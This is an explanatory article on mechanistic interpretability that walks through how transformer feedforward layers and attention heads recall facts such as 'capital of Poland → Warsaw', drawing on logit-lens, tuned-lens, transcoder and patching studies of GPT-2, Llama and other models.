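# How transformer feedforward layers recall facts by adding a relation vector

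## How a transformer builds its next word by addition

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. When asked for the capital of Poland, GPT2-Medium, a model OpenAI released in 2019, can answer "Warsaw" even though the question doesn't contain that word. The answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps a network takes to get from input to output.

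For facts of this kind, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) proposed in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that the model builds an internal state representing Poland, and that its feedforward layers, which process one word position at a time, then add a roughly constant "capital of" vector that turns this state into Warsaw. The same vector, which they call the o vector, turns China into Beijing.

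A vector is a list of numbers, and you add two vectors by adding their matching entries. "Word2Vec" in the paper's title refers to a 2013 program that gave each word one fixed vector. With those vectors, Paris minus France plus Poland gives something close to Warsaw, as though the subtraction had isolated "capital of" and the addition had applied it to Poland. Merullo and colleagues see at least a qualitative similarity between this arithmetic and what happens inside much larger networks. They looked for the pattern in models from 2019 to 2022 with 124 million to 176 billion parameters (also called weights), and studied GPT2-Medium most closely.

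### The running vector

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). It splits rare names into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 1,024 entries in GPT2-Medium.

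That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in GPT2-Medium. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, and both work by addition:

x(next) = x + attention output + feedforward output

Here x is the running vector at one token position, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) chain the layers together to show that the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and feedforward parts have added up to that point. Layers only add to the stream, so to remove "Poland", a later layer has to add a vector that cancels or outweighs it.

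The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with "key" vectors from that position and every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", then multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. Geva and colleagues point out that only heads move information between positions. In these models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

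The feedforward part (papers also write FFN or MLP) treats each position separately. In its classical form it computes

feedforward output = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the matrix W₁ maps x to a much longer vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry, and W₂ maps the result back to the size of the stream. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. In GPT-2 the x in this formula already includes the attention output of the same layer; GPT-J, a model from 2021, runs the two parts side by side. Because of σ, the output can depend on x in complicated ways, and nothing in the formula forces it to be the same for Poland as for China. If trained models do add a near-constant "capital of" vector, that is a discovery about what training produced.

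Recent models change the details but keep the addition. Llama 3 uses a gated feedforward layer, and DeepSeek-V3 divides the feedforward work among many "experts", only some of which run on a given token.

Geva and colleagues describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here Poland, capital of and Warsaw. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute at the last position, the final token of the prompt, because the vector there determines the next word. If the prompt ends with "A:", the last token is a colon. A colon's embedding contains nothing about Poland, so attention heads must bring information from earlier positions before a feedforward layer at the colon can turn Poland into Warsaw. Explaining recall in terms of feedforward layers therefore also requires explaining what the heads deliver, and when.

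### From vector to word

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "Warsaw" is 2 higher than that of "Berlin", "Warsaw" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

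The final vector is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the separate products. The score, or logit, of "Warsaw" is therefore also a sum, with one term from the embedding and one from each attention head and feedforward layer. A researcher can then calculate how much the feedforward part of layer 19, for instance, directly contributed to that logit.

Layer normalisation complicates this addition. Transformers recentre and rescale the vector before it enters each part of a layer and again before the unembedding. Most papers leave this out of their equations. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by noting that, for a fixed input, the operation comes close to multiplying everything by a single number, plus some fixed linear steps that can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The components' contributions then keep their relative sizes. But the number changes from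 prompt to prompt, so the same added vector may raise the score of "Warsaw" by different amounts in different prompts.

### Reading the vector early

A researcher can also apply the unembedding before the last layer. The vector after layer 10 has the same size as the vector after the last layer, so it too yields a score for every token. This technique, vocabulary-space reading, goes back to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who called it the logit lens. Merullo and colleagues call it early decoding and liken it to "print statements" in a program. They say the stream represents whichever token scores highest, and almost everything they say about a state that "represents Poland" depends on this method.

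One prompt that illustrates the procedure gives GPT2-Medium a worked example about Somalia, then asks for the capital of Poland. The first twelve layers decode as nonsense. At layers 15 to 18 the top token at the last position is "Poland", and from layer 19 to the end it is "Warsaw".

Such readings rest on two assumptions that may not hold. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, reading the stream at layer 15 with the final unembedding assumes that all the later layers add zero. Their average contribution may not be zero, and the network may have come to rely on it as a constant. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds a second assumption, that a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics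 of the vectors drift further apart the more layers separate them, a sign that this second assumption often fails.

The logit lens fails more badly on some models than on others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 on one example text. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Even readings that look sensible are biased towards certain words. For most layers of GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues measured a gap of 4 to 5 bits between the lens's average word probabilities and those of the model's real output. The same gap between a small and a very large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

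Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction before the unembedding:

tuned reading of x = logit-lens reading of (Ax + b)

The researchers fit a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on a 12-layer model by how often the top reading is the correct next token. After the first layer, the logit lens is right 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the eighth, they are right 17.0% and 24.6% of the time, and after the last, both are right 39.0% of the time.

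The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens, but it can hide the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model far larger and newer than GPT-2. In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix A left the vector practically unchanged, and the whole advantage came from the bias b, which is the same for every prompt. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to skip to the answer. On one prompt, the model reached "red" by way of "Mars". The logit lens showed fragments in the lower layers, then "Mars" and then "red" in the upper ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" at best further down its list. The logit lens would therefore be the better choice for finding an intermediate step, such as Poland on the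 way to Warsaw.

The same result casts some doubt on a popular view of early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top readings were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, and about 80% of these differed from the model's final output. They interpret the frequent words as statistical guesses that later layers refine. A constant b that pushes towards common words would produce much the same readings, though they report ablations of the lens that they believe confirm that the readings reflect information in the early layers.

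Gurnee and colleagues offer a different correction, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the later layers with their average linear effect on the final vector, estimated over a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which that average effect leaves the vector unchanged. The Jacobian lens recovered intermediate words more often than either of the others, and intervening on its directions changed the output more. But it gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers.

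This is fairly reassuring for the Poland example, because the change from "Poland" to "Warsaw" happens in the upper half of a GPT-2 model, and the plain logit lens works reasonably well on the GPT-2 family. It works less well on BLOOM, whose largest version Merullo and colleagues also studied. But the lens's known failure on BLOOM is to repeat the input token, which at the last position would be the colon, so this failure would not produce "Poland". Claims about what the first layers contain deserve much less confidence, whichever lens they come from.

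Even a good reading shows only what information is present at a layer, not whether the model uses it, as *PatchLens* (2026) states. A top-ranked word may vanish later, and information that later layers depend on may never reach the top of the list. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something and watch the output.

### Measures and interventions

Most of the experiments on GPT2-Medium use one-shot prompts, which give one solved example before the real question, such as France and Paris before a question about Poland. GPT-2 was not trained to answer questions, so the example shows it which relation and format to follow.

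To follow a word through the layers, researchers plot its reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by its place in the ranked list of tokens. First place gives 1, second 0.5, and tenth 0.1. The value changes a lot near the top of the list but very little further down, so a climb from place 5,000 to place 100 raises it by less than 0.01.

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative, usually zero or the component's average output, and measuring how much worse the model does. Geva and colleagues, who set outputs or attention weights to zero, call this "knockout". The method tests whether the component is necessary, but a model may have redundant routes to the same answer, so a harmless ablation does not prove that the component did nothing. Also, if later layers rely on a component's average contribution, setting it to zero can do harm that has little to do with the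 fact under study.

Patching means recording an internal vector while the model processes one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another. Gupta and colleagues recorded vectors from Pythia-6.9B while it classified the sentiment of a sentence, then inserted them at the same layer while it answered a multiple-choice question. When they patched early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but when they patched later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". By that depth, the inserted vector contained enough information to determine the kind of answer.

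Testing the claim about capitals calls for a narrower patch that moves only what a feedforward layer added and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The experimenter takes the vector that the layer added when the state decoded to "Poland", inserts it in a run where the state decodes to "China", and checks the rank of "Beijing". Success would show that the vector can turn a country into its capital outside the run it came from. Failure would be harder to interpret, because combining two runs can put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

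## What a feedforward layer adds when its output is read as words

Before moving a feedforward layer's output to another prompt, it helps to know what that output does to the word scores in its own prompt. Call the stream before the layer x, the layer's output o and the unembedding U. As with the final vector, the scores split along with the sum:

U(x + o) = Ux + Uo

The term Uo is the layer's vocabulary-space update. For each word in the vocabulary, it holds the amount by which the layer raises or lowers that word's score.

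### Keys, values and coefficients

The update splits into smaller pieces. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat the layer as a store of paired vectors. Row i of the matrix W₁ is a key, kᵢ, and column i of W₂ is a value vector, vᵢ. A key and its value vector together make up one neuron. The layer multiplies the matching entries of x and kᵢ, adds up the results (this is the dot product, kᵢ · x), and passes the total through σ. The outcome, mᵢ, is the weight on that neuron's value vector:

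feedforward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + b₂, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x + b₁ᵢ)

GPT2-Medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in all. Unlike attention weights, the mᵢ need not sum to one, so a layer can add a great deal for one prompt and very little for another.

If u is the unembedding row for "Warsaw", neuron i changes the score of "Warsaw" by mᵢ(u · vᵢ). Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call u · vᵢ the static score in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, because after training it is the same for every prompt. The coefficient mᵢ depends on the prompt but is the same for every word. Each neuron therefore has one fixed ranking of the vocabulary by static score, and the prompt only changes the factor that multiplies those scores.

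Suppose a neuron has static scores of 0.4 for "Warsaw", 0.3 for "Beijing" and −0.1 for "Poland". With a coefficient of 5, it adds 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 to their scores, and a coefficient of 10 doubles these amounts. In a prompt about China, it still raises the score of "Warsaw" more than that of "Beijing", so the choice between the two capitals has to come from elsewhere in the network.

GPT-2's σ can produce slightly negative coefficients, which reverse a neuron's ranking of words. Gated layers, such as those in Llama 3, do this routinely because their coefficient is the product of two terms, each with its own key, and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The output is still a weighted sum of fixed value vectors, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, so the decomposition also applies to recent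 models.

### What people found in the keys and values

In 2020, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons, ten per layer, and for each one collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that gave the highest coefficient. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and found at least one for every neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern.

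In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 up, more patterns concerned meaning. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to "part of" relations, as in "He was also a part of the Indian delegation". A "capital of" mechanism could use a neuron like the second, which detects a relation whatever its subject. But we can learn little about what a neuron does on ordinary text from the 25 examples in a whole training set that activate it most strongly.

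An automatic test checked whether the word each value vector favours most was the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to as much as 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing but still a small minority of value vectors. Matches were more common among value vectors that concentrate on one word. Of the 100 most concentrated, 46 had a top word that followed at least one of their neuron's 50 strongest examples. The scarcity of matches in early layers may come from the method, since the unembedding is generally a poor guide to early vectors.

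In 2022, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2, 160 and 120 in total, and listed the 30 words that each vector favoured most. Annotators marked every pattern that at least four of the 30 words shared. One GPT-2 vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom".

In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the listed words fitted a pattern. In GPT-2 about 37% did, or about 11 of a value vector's top 30 words on average. The annotators also found patterns in random vectors with the same mean and spread, where 22.7% of the words fitted for the Wikipedia model and 16% for GPT-2. Geva and colleagues believe that the annotators missed some patterns, because many tokens are fragments of words and the annotators saw them without context.

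Layer normalisation changes some of the words read from GPT-2's value vectors but keeps most of them. The lists of 30 words from before and after normalisation overlapped by 64.5% on average, while random vectors had almost no overlap.

An intervention gave these readings some causal support. Geva and colleagues picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top words included "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten vectors chosen only because an automatic toxicity scorer rated them harmless reduced it to 52.7%. The words' shared theme therefore mattered, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text.

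### Promotion and suppression

A feedforward layer could make "Warsaw" the top word by raising its score or by lowering the scores of its rivals. Geva and colleagues initially suspected that lowering played a part, because when a layer changed the stream's top word, the new one was rarely the word that the layer's own output scored highest. They conjectured that the layer had "vetoed" the old top word by lowering its score, so that a runner-up took its place.

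A 2022 experiment by Geva and colleagues suggests the opposite. They used 2,000 text examples, the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2 with the dimensions of GPT2-Medium. In each layer they took the ten neurons that contributed most, measured by the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector. They then compared saturation, their term for a layer moving the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays, with cases where a layer moved the current top word down the list.

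In GPT-2, words that rose to first place and stayed there received an average of 1.3 from each of the ten neurons, and 8.5 from the strongest. Words that lost first place received an average of 0.1, with a minimum of −3.6 and a maximum of 4.0. The first result partly reflects the experimenters' choice of cases in which a word had risen. The second is more informative. The average would be clearly negative if layers removed words by pushing them down, so the displaced words lost first place because others overtook them.

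The evidence is weaker in the Wikipedia model, where both averages are close to zero and only the strongest single pushes differ (1.2 for rising words and 0.5 for displaced ones). The ten neurons also account for only about 5% of a typical layer's total contribution, so some suppression could come from the remaining neurons.

In the last layers, 23 and 24 in this GPT-2, promotion is no longer the main effect, and some neurons sharply lower the top word's score. Geva and colleagues traced most of these extreme effects to 1.7% of the value vectors, which promote either very rare or very common words. These vectors are active mainly when the input has at most three tokens or the next word is obvious. In the Poland example, GPT2-Medium's reading changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19, before these last layers.

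### One neuron, one layer or several layers

Most of these results concern single neurons, whereas Merullo and colleagues' claim about capitals concerns the output of a whole layer. The word a layer raises most can differ from the word any of its neurons raises most. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "Beijing" and 2 to "Warsaw", and another adds 3 to "Paris" and 2 to "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is not the top word for either neuron, but it is the top word for their sum, with a score of 4.

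Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. At every layer, in at least 68% of examples, the top word of the summed output was not the top word of any neuron in the layer. In the exceptions, the shared word was usually a common one such as "the" or "of".

Whole-layer outputs are also harder for people to interpret than single value vectors. In the 2022 study, annotators could group 46% of the top words from GPT-2's whole-layer outputs, but mostly as punctuation and function words. Without those, the share was 11.8%, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors and 16% for random vectors. So even if a layer's output turns countries into capitals, its top words may not show "capital cities".

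A value vector is constant because it is a column of a weight matrix, but a layer's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, recomputed for each prompt. The output may differ between Poland and China, or it may be nearly the same, either because the same neurons are active to the same degree or because different neurons happen to add up to a similar vector. Determining whether it stays constant across prompts therefore requires an experiment on the whole output.

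"The layers add a vector" can also refer to a sum over several layers. In the Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues found that most layers left the stream's top word unchanged, while the probability of the final answer grew gradually. An answer can build up this way even if it isn't the word that any single layer raises most. A patch that moves only what layer 19 added leaves out what layers 18 and 20 added. Later layers also take layer 19's vector as part of their input, so its full effect on the final scores includes the changes it causes in their outputs.

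### Neurons or transcoder features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. That is the main argument for replacing neurons with a learned set of units. A transcoder is a substitute feedforward layer with far more neurons, few of them active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the form

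z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), transcoder output = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. They train it to reproduce the real layer's output while keeping the sum of the entries of z small:

loss = ‖feedforward(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Each transcoder unit, or feature, has an encoder vector that works like a key and a decoder vector that works like a value vector. The unembedding can translate a decoder vector into words, as it can a value vector. The sparse autoencoder, the older alternative, learns to reconstruct a single vector, so it does not model how the layer turns its input into its output.

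The early comparisons favoured transcoders, though the first did so only narrowly. In a blind test on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, nearly a tie. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. They found that transcoders scored higher and advised researchers to switch to them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests both methods on a model whose true value vectors are available for comparison, and transcoders beat autoencoders in every configuration.

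None of these comparisons shows that transcoders beat the model's own neurons. Ye and colleagues compared the two in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B and found similar scores. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, the automated description score was 0.79 for transcoder features and 0.77 for neurons when they kept only the ten most active ones. A network with random weights scored 0.68, so the score does little to distinguish good units from bad ones. One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin, and found that 11 transcoder features and 8 neurons expressed a concept. Only 23 of the transcoder features were uninterpretable, compared with 36 of the neurons, mostly because more of the features tracked a particular word or punctuation mark.

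Of the transcoder's 16,384 decoder vectors, 66% resembled no value vector in the real feedforward layer, and only 3.2% closely matched one. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated mixed neurons into their parts or learned features that the model does not use.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for features whose encoder and decoder both line up with the same neuron. These features are a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others, and in late layers they account for over half of all feature activity. A count of features, like Ye and colleagues' 3.2%, therefore understates how much of a transcoder's activity comes from copying neurons.

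The remaining features look less trustworthy. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons. Only about 22,000 of a million features recurred, close to the 20,480 units in the original layer when each neuron is counted once for positive and once for negative activity. They also tried keeping only the most active neurons and training a linear correction on the sum of their outputs. This matched the full model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the layer's output vector more accurately.

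Transcoders still have an advantage with narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that was most active on the given phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also respond to other things, while the transcoder had dedicated "red" features. Groups of neurons may be a useful compromise. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that such groups are about as interpretable as autoencoder features and better for steering a model's output.

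Transcoders can also model the summed output of several layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer version whose features learn to predict contributions to the outputs of their own feedforward layer and all later ones. In a preliminary check of two such transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features relying most on these cross-layer links were the least like any real neuron. A cross-layer feature for "capital of" would therefore need confirmation in the original model.

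Neurons are a sensible first choice for late layers, where the Poland example takes place. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Among the 257 neurons that contributed most to the answer, they found one group linked to Texas and another linked to naming a capital.

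Arora and colleagues then took the strongest neuron in the capital group, from layer 23, and scaled its activity between zero and twice its normal value on 50 such questions. In most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron's value vector is the same for every state, so one fixed vector helps produce many different capitals. However, they did not add the vector to a prompt where the neuron had been inactive.

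## Argument formation, function application and saturation

The words that score highest in a feedforward layer's output may have nothing to do with capitals, so Merullo and colleagues decoded the running vector instead, at the last position after each layer's feedforward part. They recorded the layers at which the subject and the answer each became the top-ranked word.

"Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic" divides the layer-by-layer readings into three stages. During argument formation, the top word is the subject of the question. At function application, the answer replaces the subject as the top word, usually when the feedforward part of one layer adds its output. From saturation onwards, the answer stays on top until the last layer. The first two names come from treating the relation as a function, get_capital(x), which needs an argument x before it can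 return a value. In several early layers before argument formation, neither the subject nor the answer changes noticeably in rank.

### Poland layer by layer

GPT2-Medium's layers are numbered 0 to 23. In the one-shot prompt about Poland, the top word decoded from the residual stream is the fragment "St" after layer 14, then changes to "Poland" at layer 15 and to "Warsaw" at layer 19. Merullo and colleagues also decoded the stream within layer 19, between the attention and feedforward parts. The top word there was still "Poland", so the feedforward part made the switch. The score of "Warsaw" gained on that of "Poland" gradually over several layers, so the change was less sudden than it looks from the top words alone.

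Without the worked example, GPT2-Medium answers the same question with a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", so the correct next word is "The". The top word is an opening bracket after layer 0, "A" after layers 1 to 8, "The" after layers 9 to 17, "Poland" after layers 18 to 22, and "The" again after the last layer. "Poland" becomes the top word even though the model is not about to name the capital, and "Warsaw" never does. Argument formation can therefore happen without function application or saturation.

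*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar late flip in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a prompt asked the model to count to five and introspect, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top of the Jacobian lens's list until the last few layers, where the list shifted to the next output word.

### Three tasks and six models

Merullo and colleagues looked for the stages in four sizes of GPT-2, in GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, and in the largest version of BLOOM. In the first task, the model has to name the capitals of 248 countries and territories. The second uses 200 questions about coloured objects to test only whether the model copies the format of the prompt's worked example, by changing "brown" in the question to "Brown" in the answer. In the third, the model has to give the past tense of 1,567 verbs, leaving out those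 whose present and past forms begin with the same token.

When the average reciprocal ranks of the subject and the answer are plotted after each layer, the two curves form an X. The subject's curve rises and then falls, and the answer's curve crosses it on the way up. Most of the models show this shape on the three tasks, about two thirds of the way through their layers. The switch in the Poland example comes later, after 19 of the 24 layers.

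The X-shaped pattern in the curves looks clearer in models with more layers, but that may come from the measurement. In a shallow model, the attention part of a layer may bring in the subject and the feedforward part of the same layer may replace it, so a researcher who reads the residual stream only after the feedforward part would never see the subject ranked first. Merullo and colleagues offer this explanation, and they judged the pattern's clarity by eye. The trend is therefore poor evidence that larger models rely more on the mechanism.

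The choice of prompts also guarantees half of the X. The averages include only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the answer's curve has to end at the top. The other half, the subject's temporary rise, is informative because the model does not go on to produce that word. If the last position received "Warsaw" already formed from elsewhere in the network, the answer would rise without the subject rising first.

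### Relations that are not one-to-one

All three tasks use relations that are one-to-one or close to it. For example, each country has one capital. Merullo and colleagues then tested GPT2-Medium on six more relations, three of which are not one-to-one.

| Relation | Example | Type | One-shot accuracy | Does the subject surface first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to kind | anaconda → snake, reptile | many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
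| Person to nationality | Balzac → French | many-to-one | 73.2% | No |
| Country to official language | Argentina → Spanish | many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
| Adjective to opposite | able → unable | one-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |
| Verb to third person | become → becomes | one-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| Noun to plural | album → albums | one-to-one | 51.6% | Mostly not |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations, but their result for plurals, which they call "mostly negative", fits this badly. They suggest that the model processes plurals this way only some of the time. The two new relations with a clear crossing are also the two that GPT2-Medium handles worst.

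The most useful comparison in the table is between capitals and languages. Both tasks ask about countries, and the model is usually right about languages, yet the country name appears in the lens only for capitals. The lens follows one token at a time, which might explain why a personal name split into several tokens doesn't appear, but it doesn't easily explain the missing country names in the language task.

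The evidence for all of this is the absence of a crossing. Merullo and colleagues do not report taking a vector from the language task and finding that it has no effect in another prompt, though they ran that kind of test for capitals. GPT2-Medium could still add a constant "language of" vector to a state that represents Argentina in a form the unembedding ranks low. Relation type may matter, since one added vector would have to move many subjects to the same answer, but the missing crossing does not establish that the model lacks such a vector.

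### How the country reaches the last position

Merullo and colleagues guessed that attention heads copy the subject to the last position. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) tested this in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They combined 15 phrasings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", with 15 countries to make 225 prompts without worked examples. Most of their analysis concerns GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, again counted from 0. The country becomes noticeable in the readings at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

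To find which attention heads carry the subject to the last position, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its average over the 225 prompts, which removes the information about the particular country. They then measured how much this lowered the capital's final score through the head's direct path to the output. Two heads mattered most, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10. Both attend mainly to the country's name. The more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points along the country's row of the unembedding, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

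Lv and colleagues passed the vector at the country's position through the fixed weights of head 8 in layer 9, read the result as words, and found correct capitals among the top five. The head produced some capitals even from the plain embedding of the country's name. This attention head therefore does part of what Merullo and colleagues call function application, as well as copying, before the feedforward layer completes the switch from country to capital. The head is inactive on a second task, which asks who developed a product such as the iPhone, while head 0 of layer 10 is active on both tasks.

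With one or two worked examples in the prompt, another copying head in layer 8 becomes important, and the country and the capital emerge at that layer instead of layer 9. When Lv and colleagues changed the prompt from "the capital of France is" to "France's capital is", the country's probability at layer 9 dropped from about 50% to 5%, and "located" became the usual top word. Adding an example removed the difference.

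### What the feedforward layers do with it

A layer adds the outputs of all its heads with equal weight, so something has to make the useful ones stand out. Lv and colleagues proposed that the feedforward part does this, and they approximated its output as

feedforward output ≈ b + w₀a₀ + w₁a₁ + … + w₁₁a₁₁ + w_r r

Here a₀ to a₁₁ are the outputs of the layer's twelve heads, r is the residual stream as it enters the layer, each w is a single number, and b is one vector shared by all 225 prompts. The w values and b were fitted by gradient descent, separately for each layer. The feedforward part adds to a head's output when that head's w is positive and cancels some of it when w is negative.

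At layer 9 the largest coefficient is 0.08, for head 8, which carries the country. Only two others are positive. The most negative is −0.64, for head 11, so 36% of that head's output remains in the stream. The feedforward layer therefore amplifies the country by only 8%, and the country stands out mainly because the layer cancels some of the other heads' output.

Lv and colleagues report a fitting error below 2% in every layer. They calculate it by dividing the root mean squared error by the length of the whole output vector. If they averaged over the vector's 768 entries, as is usual, an error of 1.7% means that the fit misses by nearly half the vector's length. Their test of the model's behaviour is more reassuring, because replacing every feedforward output with its fitted version changed the average final score of the capital by only 0.07, on a score of about 13.

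The switch happens in the feedforward part of layer 10, but reading that layer's output as words does not reveal it. Read this way, the output gives countries and capitals alike a probability of zero. Its cosine similarity (a measure of alignment from −1 to 1) is 0.048 with the country's unembedding row and 0.034 with the capital's, so it is barely aligned with either. But the stream already scores both words highly, so a small push away from one and towards the other is enough to reverse their order. Lv and colleagues advise caution about reading the outputs of heads and feedforward layers as words, because the method can miss such effects.

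If a vector moves the residual stream from France to Paris, its projection onto the plane containing the two words' unembedding rows should line up with the difference, Paris minus France. The cosine similarity is 0.361 for the feedforward layer's whole output and 0.946 for b alone. Since b is a part of the output that is the same for every country and points from country to capital, it is a good candidate for the "capital of" vector.

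There are two reasons to trust that number less. First, a random direction in a plane would line up this well with a given country-capital pair about one time in ten, though agreement across 15 pairs is less likely to happen by chance. Second, the fit is less stable at layer 10 than at layer 9. Lv and colleagues fitted each layer four times on different parts of the data, and at layer 10 the coefficient of head 8 ranged from −0.33 to −1.43. If a head writes nearly the same thing on every prompt, the regression can assign its contribution to either that head or b, so the split between them is somewhat arbitrary.

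The similarity between the projected b and the difference is 0.661 in GPT-2 Medium (layer 15) and 0.821 in GPT-2 Large (layer 27). In Llama 2 7B, it is about 0.88 at layer 19 and 0.77 at layer 22. The vector points in roughly the right direction in all three models, but it is less closely aligned than in GPT-2 Small, where the similarity is 0.946.

### After the answer has surfaced

Merullo and colleagues describe saturation as the point where the model has found the answer and stops updating its prediction. When Lv and colleagues plotted probabilities instead of ranks, however, they found that in GPT-2 small the probabilities of the country and the capital both drop sharply in the last two layers. The capital ends at 5.53% in prompts without examples, and the drop is milder with one or two examples. A word can lose most of its probability and still rank first, so a plot of ranks would not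 show this drop.

Two parts of the last layer lower the capital's probability. Most of the layer's heads attend to the first token of the prompt and write common tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop into the stream. The feedforward part then adds a vector that points from the answer towards an average of the unembedding rows, weighted by how often each word occurs. When Lv and colleagues stopped the heads from attending to the first token and subtracted the fitted b, the capital's probability rose to 25.93%. They think the model learns this behaviour because training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They tested the claim about the weighted average only on GPT-2, where word counts for the training text were available, and they call the evidence anecdotal.

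In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, the attention heads help the correct answer, but the feedforward part still lowers it. The base model ends at 29.11% for the capital and the chat version at 76.60%. *Darkness Visible* gives a similar small example in which a model completes "Abraham" with "Lincoln" from layer 0 and the last feedforward layer slightly reduces its confidence.

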